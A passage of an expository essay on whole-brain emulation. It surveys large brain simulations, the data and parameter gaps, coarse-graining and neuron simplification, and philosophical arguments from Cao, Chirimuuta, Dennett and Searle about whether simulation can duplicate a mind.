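In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, supplied the data on cell types and connections. The model divides the cortex into 86 connected regions.

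Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) adds that each neuron has 15 kinds of ion channel and a changing level of calcium. In the full-scale run, one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. Arkhipov considered this fast, since even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

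The run also provides a check on the estimates in the previous section. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, put its speed at an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of what Fugaku reaches on the Linpack test. Over 32 seconds, that comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion per neuron. At the same rate, 86 billion neurons would need

86 billion × 26 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per simulated second,

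which is about twice the round figure of 10²¹ for the detailed electrical model. The agreement is partly luck. Fugaku's neurons had hundreds of compartments instead of 10,000, so each compartment took much more arithmetic than the estimate assumed.

The model omits plasticity, so its synapses never change with experience. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how large groups of neurons respond, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov said improving any of these would take much more data than anyone has. The announcements describe the model's size and speed but do not compare its activity with recordings from mice. Arkhipov expects a model of a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku, but cautions that being able to run a model does not make it accurate or complete.

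### Human-scale models with simplified neurons

Models made of point neurons can be far larger. In 2009, IBM researchers ran what they called a cat-scale cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, on 147,456 processors. The title of the IBM paper gives a total of 10¹³ (10 trillion) synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives 0.887 trillion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, because it would mean about 550 synapses per neuron, when IBM's earlier mouse and rat models had 6,300 to 8,000. The simulation ran 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing, so if the neurons fired twice a second, simulating one second of activity took more than 20 minutes.

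Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) called it the first simulation of that size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task. All its neurons followed the same simplified model. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of real speed, which would take ten hours. The neurons had fewer than 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI cannot show individual cells.

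Lu and colleagues then fitted the model to functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Each point in such a scan typically covers a cube of brain 3 millimetres on a side, containing on the order of a million neurons, and blood oxygen responds to their activity over several seconds. Many different patterns of spikes would produce the same signal, so a model can match the scan closely even if almost every neuron fires at the wrong times.

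European researchers plan a human-scale run on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) calculated that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, the size of the human cortex, would fit. Tangermann reported in January 2026 that the team had demonstrated such a network, but the largest one they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. That run used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, whose rules did not allow a bigger one. For larger sizes, the team had four GPUs build their share of an imaginary network and measured the memory and time this took, without simulating any activity. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (June 2026) described a different brain project, an AI model that maps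 cell structure in images from 21 post-mortem brains.

In the largest run to date, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in China. They divided the brain into nearly 20,000 blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. They used diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, to set the probability of a connection between any two blocks, and drew the strength and delay of each synapse at random.

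This run needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold the model. Together, those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, which is within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated for a human-scale simulation. The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of LineShine's Linpack score and close to its HPCG score. Brain simulation on this machine is therefore about as inefficient as we assumed in the previous section.

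Feng and colleagues also found a way to avoid storing synapses. A random-number generator always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. When a neuron fires, the program derives a seed from the neuron's identity and regenerates the list of its targets, with the strength and delay of each connection. In a test on 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, memory use fell to 21.8 per cent of the original. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan software does not store individual synapses either.

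Regenerating the synapses from a short formula instead of storing them only works because they are random and never change. In a real brain, experience has altered synapses individually, and no short formula could regenerate them. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store every synapse, so it would need more memory than this simulation used, even with equally simple neurons.

### Flies and worms

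Much smaller models have passed more demanding tests. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit-fly brain based on a complete wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons that other scientists had reconstructed from electron microscope images. Each neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Each connection's strength depended on its number of synapses, and its sign depended on whether the sending neuron's transmitter excites or inhibits.

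Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They predicted which neurons take part in feeding, then tested predictions by switching neurons on in living flies. The model's predictions also matched experiments on a circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. So the wiring and transmitters were enough to predict part of a reflex, without measurements of each neuron's ion channels.

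The success may not extend far beyond reflexes. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, whereas a living brain is always active. Schons also notes that the model does not fly, learn or court.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed 136-neuron model of the worm's sensory and movement circuits to a simulated body. The body's movements change the signals to the sensory neurons, and these signals affect the next movement. The simulated worm crawls towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

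No one has a complete working copy of the worm's nervous system, even though computers are powerful enough to run one. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Recording what the worm's neurons do is harder. The best recordings capture about half of them in a worm held still. In a worm that moves freely, they capture less than a third, because its head swings too fast and its body bends into too many shapes for software to track.

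### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's brain models as "severely data-constrained". Electron microscopy shows each neuron's shape and where it touches others, but reveals little about which neurotransmitter the cell uses, which receptors a synapse has, or how many ion channels of each kind are in the membrane. These properties determine the conductances in the Hodgkin–Huxley and synapse equations, so two neurons with the same shape and connections can respond very differently.

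Recordings of activity could supply some of the missing information, but no one has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when calcium enters them, comes closest. It covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but the glow fades slowly, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

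Recording a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements per second. Schons assumes that a complete recording needs 200 measurements per neuron per second. For a human brain, that makes 17 trillion measurements per second, or 860,000 times as many. Present methods also would not reach most of those neurons, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and light from deep in the brain scatters before it reaches a microscope.

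Modellers also need the wiring and the activity to come from the same animal, because a model that combines one mouse's wiring with another's activity may not behave like either mouse. Researchers have to record the activity while the animal is alive, then slice its brain to trace the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues found very few data sets of this kind.

Wiring diagrams are becoming cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm diagram and $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks newer methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. One of these methods, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope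 can show the synapses. It also preserves molecular labels, so it could reveal some of the receptors and channels that electron microscopes miss.

### How many parameters a human model needs

The detailed electrical model in the previous section has 8.6 × 10¹⁴ compartments, each with one synapse. Suppose a compartment needs eight parameters: its length, its thickness and the densities of six kinds of ion channel. Its synapse might need five more, for the strengths of the AMPA and NMDA receptors, the probability of releasing neurotransmitter, the time to recover and the delay before a spike arrives. The total is

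13 × 8.6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ parameters.

An instrument that measured a million parameters every second would take about 350 years to measure the parameters of a whole brain. This estimate assumes about 130,000 parameters per neuron, which is conservative, since Schons reports that detailed models of a single neuron often have millions. A simple neuron model has between 100 and 10,000 parameters, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for a whole brain.

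Modellers sort neurons into types so that they have fewer to measure. They record from a sample of each type and give every neuron of that type the same values, or values drawn at random from the range in the sample. If each of Blue Brain's 207 types had 100 electrical parameters, about 20,000 numbers would describe the electrical properties of all the neurons, however many the model contained. This method loses what distinguishes one neuron from another of the same type. The loss may not matter for a study of how seizures spread, but it matters for a copy of a particular person, whose memories depend at least partly on the strengths of individual synapses.

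Modellers fit the values that nobody has measured. They run the model with trial values, compare its output with a recording and adjust the values until the two agree. But many sets of values may fit equally well. Suppose a patch of membrane has two kinds of potassium channel that are both partly open at rest. Injecting a small, steady current measures only their combined conductance. If that is 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre, a split of 0.1 and 0.2 fits as well as one of 0.25 and 0.05. The two versions could behave differently during a spike, when one kind of channel opens further than the other.

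Hodgkin and Huxley avoided this problem by removing the sodium to isolate the potassium current. For whole circuits, Zanichelli and colleagues likewise recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and record how the others respond, because several sets of parameters often fit recordings of activity alone.

Fitting is also slow for large models. At the speed of the Fudan run, testing 1,000 parameter sets on five minutes of activity each would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year. *Mechanistic bridges* notes that large spiking models are poorly suited to repeated trials of this kind or to fitting an individual's brain.

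For some mechanisms, there is too little data to make even a reasonable guess. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out of their human-scale model because the evidence was not enough to set reliable values for it across the whole brain.

### Feasibility and fidelity

The largest simulations show that existing machines can hold 86 billion point neurons and deliver spikes among them, and can run ten million neurons with realistic branches at a tolerable speed. Most of the parameters in these simulations are guesses, but the results are still good evidence of what computers can do, because multiplying by a wrong synaptic strength takes about as long as multiplying by the right one.

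The human-scale runs are limited even as tests of computing capacity. They used identical or random components, which are easier to store than a real brain's. Wrong parameters can also change how often neurons fire, and so how many spikes the machine has to deliver. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning, random synaptic failures and dendrites would greatly increase the computation. They would also like simulations to run much faster than real time, because learning and many brain diseases develop over weeks or months. One simulated month would take ten years at the speed of the Fudan run.

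None of this evidence bears on whether the models behave like the brains they represent. Matching a realistic average firing rate is a weak test, because very different networks can have the same rate. Golosio and colleagues tested new software by running the macaque model and comparing the spikes with those from an earlier version. This checks whether the software solves the model's equations consistently, but not whether the equations accurately describe a macaque brain. Feng and colleagues compared a normal and an epileptic version of their model using 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, and acknowledged an apparent mismatch between such simulations and functional MRI.

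Requiring a simulation to match every spike would be too strict. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one human cortical hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons, in which the effect of changing a single spike spread almost as fast as the delays between neurons allowed. Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing a model on activity not used to fit it, on its response to neurons being switched on or off, and on the behaviour of a simulated body. The fly model has passed tests of this kind for feeding and grooming, so the evidence for its fidelity is stronger than for either human-scale model, although it has 600,000 times fewer neurons.

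Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, quoted by Tangermann, says researchers can simulate something the size of a brain but not the brain itself. Present evidence supports him, mainly because researchers lack the necessary measurements. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish or fruit-fly brain in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. Even with far more computing power, researchers may have to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release, an inference nobody can yet make reliably, even for a worm.

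## How much biological detail a working copy needs

Researchers could take fewer measurements if a working copy did not need all of the brain's detail. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations replace the motions of thousands of channel proteins with three numbers and still predict a spike. This counts against the opening premise of the feasibility objection, that a faithful simulation must include every cellular detail. It is less clear how much further modellers can simplify.

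### Pressure without molecules

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. To describe it exactly, a physicist would need the position and velocity of every molecule, or 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. To predict the pressure on the container's walls, three numbers are enough: the number of molecules N, the temperature T and the volume V. If k is Boltzmann's constant, the pressure is

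NkT ÷ V = (2.5 × 10²²) × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 293 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 101,000 pascals,

which is normal atmospheric pressure. Physicists call this coarse-graining: a few variables replace a great many and predict the same larger-scale behaviour.

Coarse-graining works for air partly because air has so many molecules. When N molecules move independently, random variations in their combined effect are about 1/√N of the total, or less than one part in 100 billion for a litre of air. The molecules' rapid collisions also help. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, so the gas settles long before a piston pushed by hand has moved noticeably. This gap between fast small-scale events and slow large-scale ones is called scale separation.

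The same idea gives a test for any system. Suppose f is the rule that updates the full state x, and c(x) is the list of coarse variables calculated from x. Leaving inputs aside, coarse-graining works if some simpler rule F satisfies

c(f(x)) ≈ F(c(x))

in every state the system is likely to reach. Two systems with the same coarse variables now must have nearly the same ones later, however much their details differ.

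Large patches of membrane pass this test. If a patch has 1,000 channels that are each open half the time, the number open varies by about 3 per cent, so an average describes it well. With only 10 channels, the variation is 32 per cent, and an average describes the patch poorly.

Whole brains are harder to simplify than air. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, said that adding particles can make a gas easier to describe, while adding components usually makes a biological system more complex. One reason is that synapses, unlike air molecules, are not interchangeable. A modeller can average over the molecules inside one synapse, but averaging over a thousand synapses would erase any information stored in their individual strengths.

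Strong coupling between scales, which Milinkovic and Aru emphasise, does not by itself rule out coarse-graining. Every molecule in a gas contributes to the pressure, and compressing the gas with a piston speeds the molecules up, yet three numbers are enough to describe the gas's large-scale state. To rule out coarse-graining, critics would have to show that two brains with the same values for the coarse variables soon behave differently.

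### Replacing a detailed neuron with a simpler one

Modellers have long tried to simplify models of branching neurons. In 1994, Paul Pinsky and John Rinzel reduced a 19-compartment model of a hippocampal neuron to two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the dendrites. The small model still produced single spikes and bursts much as the large one did. Models with two to five compartments can preserve much of a neuron's spike timing, but a model with a single dendritic compartment cannot distinguish inputs on different branches.

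Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate model neurons to find out how much complexity the branches add. Each unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs and passes the result through a simple function. The most complex target was a model of a rat neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. The networks received the same random input spikes as the model neuron and had to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

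| Model neuron | Network that fitted it well | Spike score | Typical voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 unit | 0.997 | 1.23 mV |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 | 0.58 mV |
| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 | 0.71 mV |

For the full layer 5 neuron, the network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. The peer-reviewed version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needs five to eight layers.

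NMDA receptors accounted for most of the difference because their current depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. Without these receptors, a single layer was enough, and input to the farthest dendrites had almost no effect on the prediction.

The spike score is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one, so guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.99 does not mean that the network predicts 99 per cent of spikes correctly. For the integrate-and-fire neuron, which fired 2.1 times a second, Beniaguev and colleagues showed results in which the network falsely predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds. That is about two false spikes a second, roughly as many as the real ones, although some may be real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

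The network's seven layers of 128 units make 896 in total, and ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 point neurons. This count is an upper limit, since a smaller network that the training did not find might do as well. A single point neuron is clearly too simple to reproduce this cell's output, but a model does not need every compartment and channel to do so.

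The detailed model used as the target was itself a simulation that left out glia, organelles and changes in synapses, so the result cannot show that a working copy could do without them. The test also covered only one neuron at a time. In a network, each neuron's errors would become part of the next neuron's input.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A small circuit in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in the stomach. Three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, and the sequence repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm.

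They represented the circuit by three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero (no synapse) to 100 nanosiemens. Then they simulated every combination:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of the model circuits, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 were within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons and every strength tested for six of the seven synapses. The seventh synapse had to be weak, as it is in real animals.

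Model circuits with almost identical rhythms could still have very different parameters. Prinz and colleagues chose one fast, one medium and one slow rhythm and looked for circuits that matched each within 10 per cent on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most synapses in each group varied across their full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a later set of model circuits, in which 7 of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

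These results suggest that a copy can work without exact values for every synapse and channel, which would make measurement easier. Some circuits kept a normal rhythm with a synapse missing. But 98 per cent of the combinations failed to produce a normal rhythm, so the values have to suit each other, and a modeller cannot safely leave out synapses at random.

Circuits that behave alike in one condition may behave differently in another. In the earlier example of a membrane patch, two kinds of potassium channel could contribute 0.1 and 0.2 millisiemens per square centimetre in one patch, and 0.25 and 0.05 in another, giving both a total conductance of 0.3. A drug that blocks the first kind leaves 0.2 in one patch and 0.05 in the other. Warming can also make the totals differ: if it doubles the conductance of the first kind and raises that of the second by half, they become 0.5 and 0.575.

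Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that far fewer circuits might pass if they also had to respond properly to neuromodulators. Later work supports this. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that injecting current into a rhythmic circuit can reveal connection strengths that its normal activity hides. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* notes that modellers have found pyloric circuits that work over a range of temperatures, so some circuits still pass a stricter test.

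Real animals may not vary as much as the models do. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show whether they do. Either way, the variation is a problem for copying a particular brain, because a copy with the wrong set of values might pass every test at rest and then respond to a fever or a sedative as a different animal would.

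### Chemistry, glia and electric fields

Tests that last a few seconds provide little evidence about the slow processes that change how neurons respond. Learning is the clearest example. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, a book on simplification in neuroscience, points out that biologists once expected a handful of proteins to explain transmission and learning at a synapse, but have found 2,000 to 3,000 kinds. Experiments on the cerebellum have also revealed a surprising variety of learning rules, whereas the standard account had only one.

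The computing power needed to include this chemistry depends on how well it can be simplified. Tracking 2,500 proteins at each of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 125 times as many variables as the detailed electrical model. If five variables per synapse could predict the same changes in strength, they would increase the electrical model's total by only a quarter. One variable for strength is probably too few, because two synapses that are equally strong now can respond differently to the next bout of activity if their pasts differ. Strength alone therefore fails the test for coarse-graining. Nobody knows how many extra variables would be enough.

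Neuromodulators and nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, spread beyond individual synapses. Tracking 100 such substances in each 10-micrometre cube of the brain would add less than 1 per cent to the number of variables in the detailed electrical model, not counting the receptors they act on. Measuring them is harder, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neuromodulators still cover very little of the brain.

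Glia can affect behaviour directly. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, by the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), cites experiments in which astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, controlled fruit flies' startle responses and their movement towards or away from chemicals. A model in which astrocytes only kept neurons alive would miss this. Neurons also influence each other weakly through electric fields. In slices of rat cortex, fields that shift a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt can change the timing of its spikes.

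These findings show that a model of neurons and synapses alone may be incomplete, but they don't show that a model must include every molecule involved. For instance, a program can store an electric field without tracking which cells produced it. Averages are less reliable where a few ions can set off a large release of calcium, as in the smallest dendritic spines.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

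Because of chaos, even a very detailed copy would soon stop matching the original spike for spike. If small errors grow tenfold every 50 milliseconds, an error of a millionth of a millivolt reaches 1 millivolt in 300 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely would delay this by only another 300 milliseconds.

Even the original brain, restarted from the same state, would not repeat itself, because ion channels open at random and synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that errors in the model and its parameters stay smaller than the brain's noise.

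Koene gives a reason to think this is achievable. Brains use bursts of spikes, rhythms and groups of neurons with overlapping roles to make signals more reliable, so behaviour should not depend on the exact timing of every spike. In the same interview, Muehlhauser asked about the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's claim that consciousness cannot be computed because it results from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene replied that Nicolelis had given no evidence that it matters whether the interacting parts are cells or components of an emulation. A computer can also simulate a nonlinear, chaotic system step by step without predicting its exact future, as weather models do.

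The weakness of the noise criterion is that small errors can add up when they all point the same way. Suppose a neuron sums 10,000 equal inputs. If each has an independent random error of 10 per cent, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.1 per cent. If every input is instead 1 per cent too strong, the total is off by 1 per cent, ten times as much. This consistent error also persists, so it could change how often the neuron fires and what the brain learns over the following weeks.

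It is also hard to know how much of the brain's variability is noise. A neuron may respond differently to the same picture on two occasions by chance, or because of an unrecorded change in attention or in a neuromodulator. Treating the effect of such a change as noise would allow the copy too much error. A better criterion would require the copy to produce the same range of behaviour as the original, with the same probabilities, in many different conditions.

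### Whether function can be separated from biological material

A related idea in philosophy is multiple realizability, which holds that systems made of different materials can have the same mental states. Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao argues that it is much less likely, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made of.

Cao's argument starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what the brain's parts do. On this view, a copy has to reproduce everything they do that matters. Besides sending spikes, neurons release and respond to diffusing chemicals, and they change their own future responses. A single substance often has several jobs. ATP, for example, supplies energy to the cell and also carries signals between cells. A replacement would have to do all this at once and at the right speed, and each extra requirement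 rules out more materials. Perhaps only something very like living tissue would meet them all.

Cao uses colour as an example. Being greyish-pink is not part of the brain's function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green copy may be impossible in our world.

The argument concerns the brain's functional organisation, and Cao leaves open whether the same organisation always comes with the same experience. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities, such as recognising objects under restricted conditions, because those abilities depend on fewer properties.

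Weiskopf (2020) defends multiple realizability against earlier critics by comparing species. In early vision, different physical mechanisms have converged on the same functions at several levels. The comparison shows that living tissue can perform some functions in more than one way, but it does not answer Cao's doubts about silicon because all of Weiskopf's examples are biological.

A more direct reply is that Cao's argument applies best to a part that has to work inside a living brain. A chip replacing one neuron would have to exchange real ATP and nitric oxide with its neighbours. A program that simulates the whole brain can represent both substances as numbers, because it has no living neighbours. Cao's remaining objection is that a simulation can be too inefficient to run in the time and space available. That is true of simulating single molecules, but most of the processes Cao lists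 would need far less computing if averages can represent them.

Chirimuuta goes further and argues that only a near-duplicate of a neuron could match its inputs and outputs exactly. The book compares this to Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it shows. Scientists simplify to understand, but Chirimuuta thinks they go wrong when they treat what they left out as unimportant. Chirimuuta adds in *The Details Might Just Matter* that engineers designed computers to have separate hardware and software, while biologists have found no such clean division in brains.

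In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Carrie Figdor asked why modellers could not add parameters for glia and whatever else turns out to matter. Chirimuuta answered that structure and function depend on each other throughout biology. For example, a protein does its job because of how it is folded. An ordinary digital computer reproduces very few of a cell's structures. Figdor replied that the brain's complexity does not show that copying its function is impossible.

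Figdor has the stronger argument about feasibility. A channel protein's function does depend on its shape, but the Hodgkin–Huxley equations predict the current through thousands of channels without describing the shape of any. Every model, including the gas law, leaves something out, and the omission matters only if it changes the behaviour the model is meant to predict. Chirimuuta also concedes that neurons can keep working normally while the composition of their membranes changes. In an earlier review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compared such stable functions to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it changes. The review suggested looking for these functions at a middle level of description, which is close to arguing for coarse-graining.

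Chirimuuta makes a stronger point when she warns that nobody has yet shown which details are relevant and which are not. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* treats telling them apart as an empirical task that scientists carry out whenever they build a model.

### Experiments that could settle the level

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, using data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual animals. Researchers could then build the most detailed model possible and remove one feature at a time, such as glia, neuromodulators or dendrite shapes.

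After removing each feature, researchers would have to refit the remaining parameters, because otherwise the simpler model might fail only for lack of tuning. They would then compare its predictions with new recordings. If the model's errors are no larger than the animal's own variation when the same test is repeated, the missing feature was not needed for that behaviour in those conditions.

Test conditions need to vary enough to separate models that normally behave alike. Worms suit tests of individual neurons' effects, and researchers have proposed activating neurons across the worm's whole nervous system with light and recording how the others respond. Zebrafish larvae suit tests with drugs and temperature changes, since calcium imaging covers nearly their whole brain and their body temperature follows the water's. Researchers could train flies to avoid an odour and test their memory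 a day later. If a model with a few variables per synapse predicted what the flies remembered, modellers could leave out most of the synapse's chemistry for that task. Researchers could also check whether a model without active astrocytes still predicts the startle response.

Koene considers the fly a better guide to mammal brains than the worm. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Koene said that worm neurons generally work without spikes and that each has its own specialised job, so the worm's 302 neurons are more like 302 brain regions. Fly brains also handle vision and walking on limbs, as mammal brains do.

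Success in flies would still leave some doubt about humans, because a detail that makes no difference to a fly could matter in a human brain. The graded calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human dendrites might be one such detail. Modellers would have to repeat the tests on mammalian tissue before relying on the simpler model.

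## The comparison with a simulated nuclear explosion

If the description objection is right, even a simulation that copied every detail of a brain that matters would have no mind. Critics support the objection by comparing the simulated brain to a simulated nuclear explosion.

### What an explosion simulation does

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Its weapons laboratories have since relied heavily on computer models to check that ageing warheads would still work, and the government bought El Capitan mainly for this purpose.

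Like a brain simulation, a simulation of a nuclear explosion updates its stored numbers at every time step. These represent the pressure, temperature and density in small regions of space, and the program calculates how particles and radiation carry energy from one region to another. Scientists check the results against laboratory experiments and records of past tests.

For the early growth of a blast in open air, one formula gives a fair estimate. If an explosion releases energy E at a point in air of density ρ, the blast wave's radius after time t is roughly

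R = (E t² ÷ ρ)^(1/5).

A 15-kiloton explosion, about the size of the one at Hiroshima, releases 6.3 × 10¹³ joules. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so after 25 milliseconds the explosion's radius is about 127 metres. A person can work this out on paper, and a supercomputer can calculate the same kind of answer for a huge number of places and moments. Neither calculation causes an explosion, which is why people value them.

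### Heat and yield

The computer does release some energy of its own, because it turns nearly all its electricity into heat. For a 30-megawatt machine, this comes to

30 million joules per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹² joules per day,

or about 4 per cent of the energy of the 15-kiloton explosion. After 24 days, the machine would have released as much energy as the bomb. But it would have done so slowly, through its cooling system, and it would have released about as much if it had spent the 24 days on weather forecasts.

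| Simulated event | Computer and running time | Energy of the event (joules) | Heat from the computer (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-kiloton explosion | 50-watt laptop, one hour | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁵ |
| 15-kiloton explosion | 30-megawatt supercomputer, one day | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| 15-megaton explosion | 30-megawatt supercomputer, one day | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| Still air in a sealed room | 30-megawatt supercomputer, one day | 0 | 2.6 × 10¹² |

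A computer that simulates a release of 6.3 × 10¹³ joules gives off only the heat from its own operation, which depends on how long it runs and how hard its chips work. Making the simulated bomb a thousand times more powerful changes some numbers in memory but adds no heat unless the calculation takes longer.

### Dennett's hurricane

Philosophers were making this kind of comparison in the 1970s. Daniel Dennett used a simulated hurricane in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978; also in *Brainstorms*). A good hurricane simulation turns descriptions of the weather into descriptions of what the storm will do. Dennett wrote that expecting to get wet beside it would be "like cowering before the word 'lion'".

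Dennett then imagined a pain program of the same type. A user types that an anvil has fallen two feet onto someone's left foot, and the program replies that the person is hopping about and screaming. A sceptic complains that this covers only outward behaviour, so the programmer adds nerve activity and the formation of a memory. When the sceptic says the pain itself is missing, the programmer makes the program report a pain in the left foot, and then describe how it grows from a dull pressure into stabbing anguish. The sceptic still objects that nothing in the computer is like pain.

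Dennett agreed that nothing in the program was in pain, but thought the sceptic was "barking up the wrong tree". The program was meant to express a theory of pain and work out its consequences, which it could do without producing any pain.

Dennett suggested building a robot for the sceptic who wants a machine that does something instead of describing it. The pain program would control the robot, which would tremble, duck falling objects and say where it hurts. A sceptic who rejects the robot too must be asking for real pain made artificially, much as the urea that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesised in 1828 was real urea. The hurricane comparison therefore shows that a description of pain need not contain any pain, but it leaves open whether someone could build a machine that feels it.

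In a footnote, Dennett admitted that describing and doing are not always easy to tell apart. His example was Terry Winograd's program, which moves blocks in a world that exists only inside the computer. When it "puts a cube on the table", it is unclear whether the program is acting or describing an action. Dennett credited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with the more general point that a computer's states can be interpreted either as describing some other system or as being an instance of the behaviour that the theory predicts.

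Dennett's pain program produces sentences about pain because its programmer wrote a theory of pain into it, but a biophysical simulation contains only rules for voltages, channels and synapses. If the simulation represents pain at all, it does so through the same pattern of changes that accompanies pain in the brain.

### Searle's fire and rainstorm

Two years later, John Searle (1980) used similar examples in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to support a stronger conclusion. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He wrote that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the houses nearby, or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. He thought that expecting a simulation of understanding to understand was the same mistake, which he called confusing simulation with duplication. He thought the same was true of pain and love.

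These examples come near the end of the paper, after its main argument, known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the man runs one by following the rules and still does not understand Chinese.

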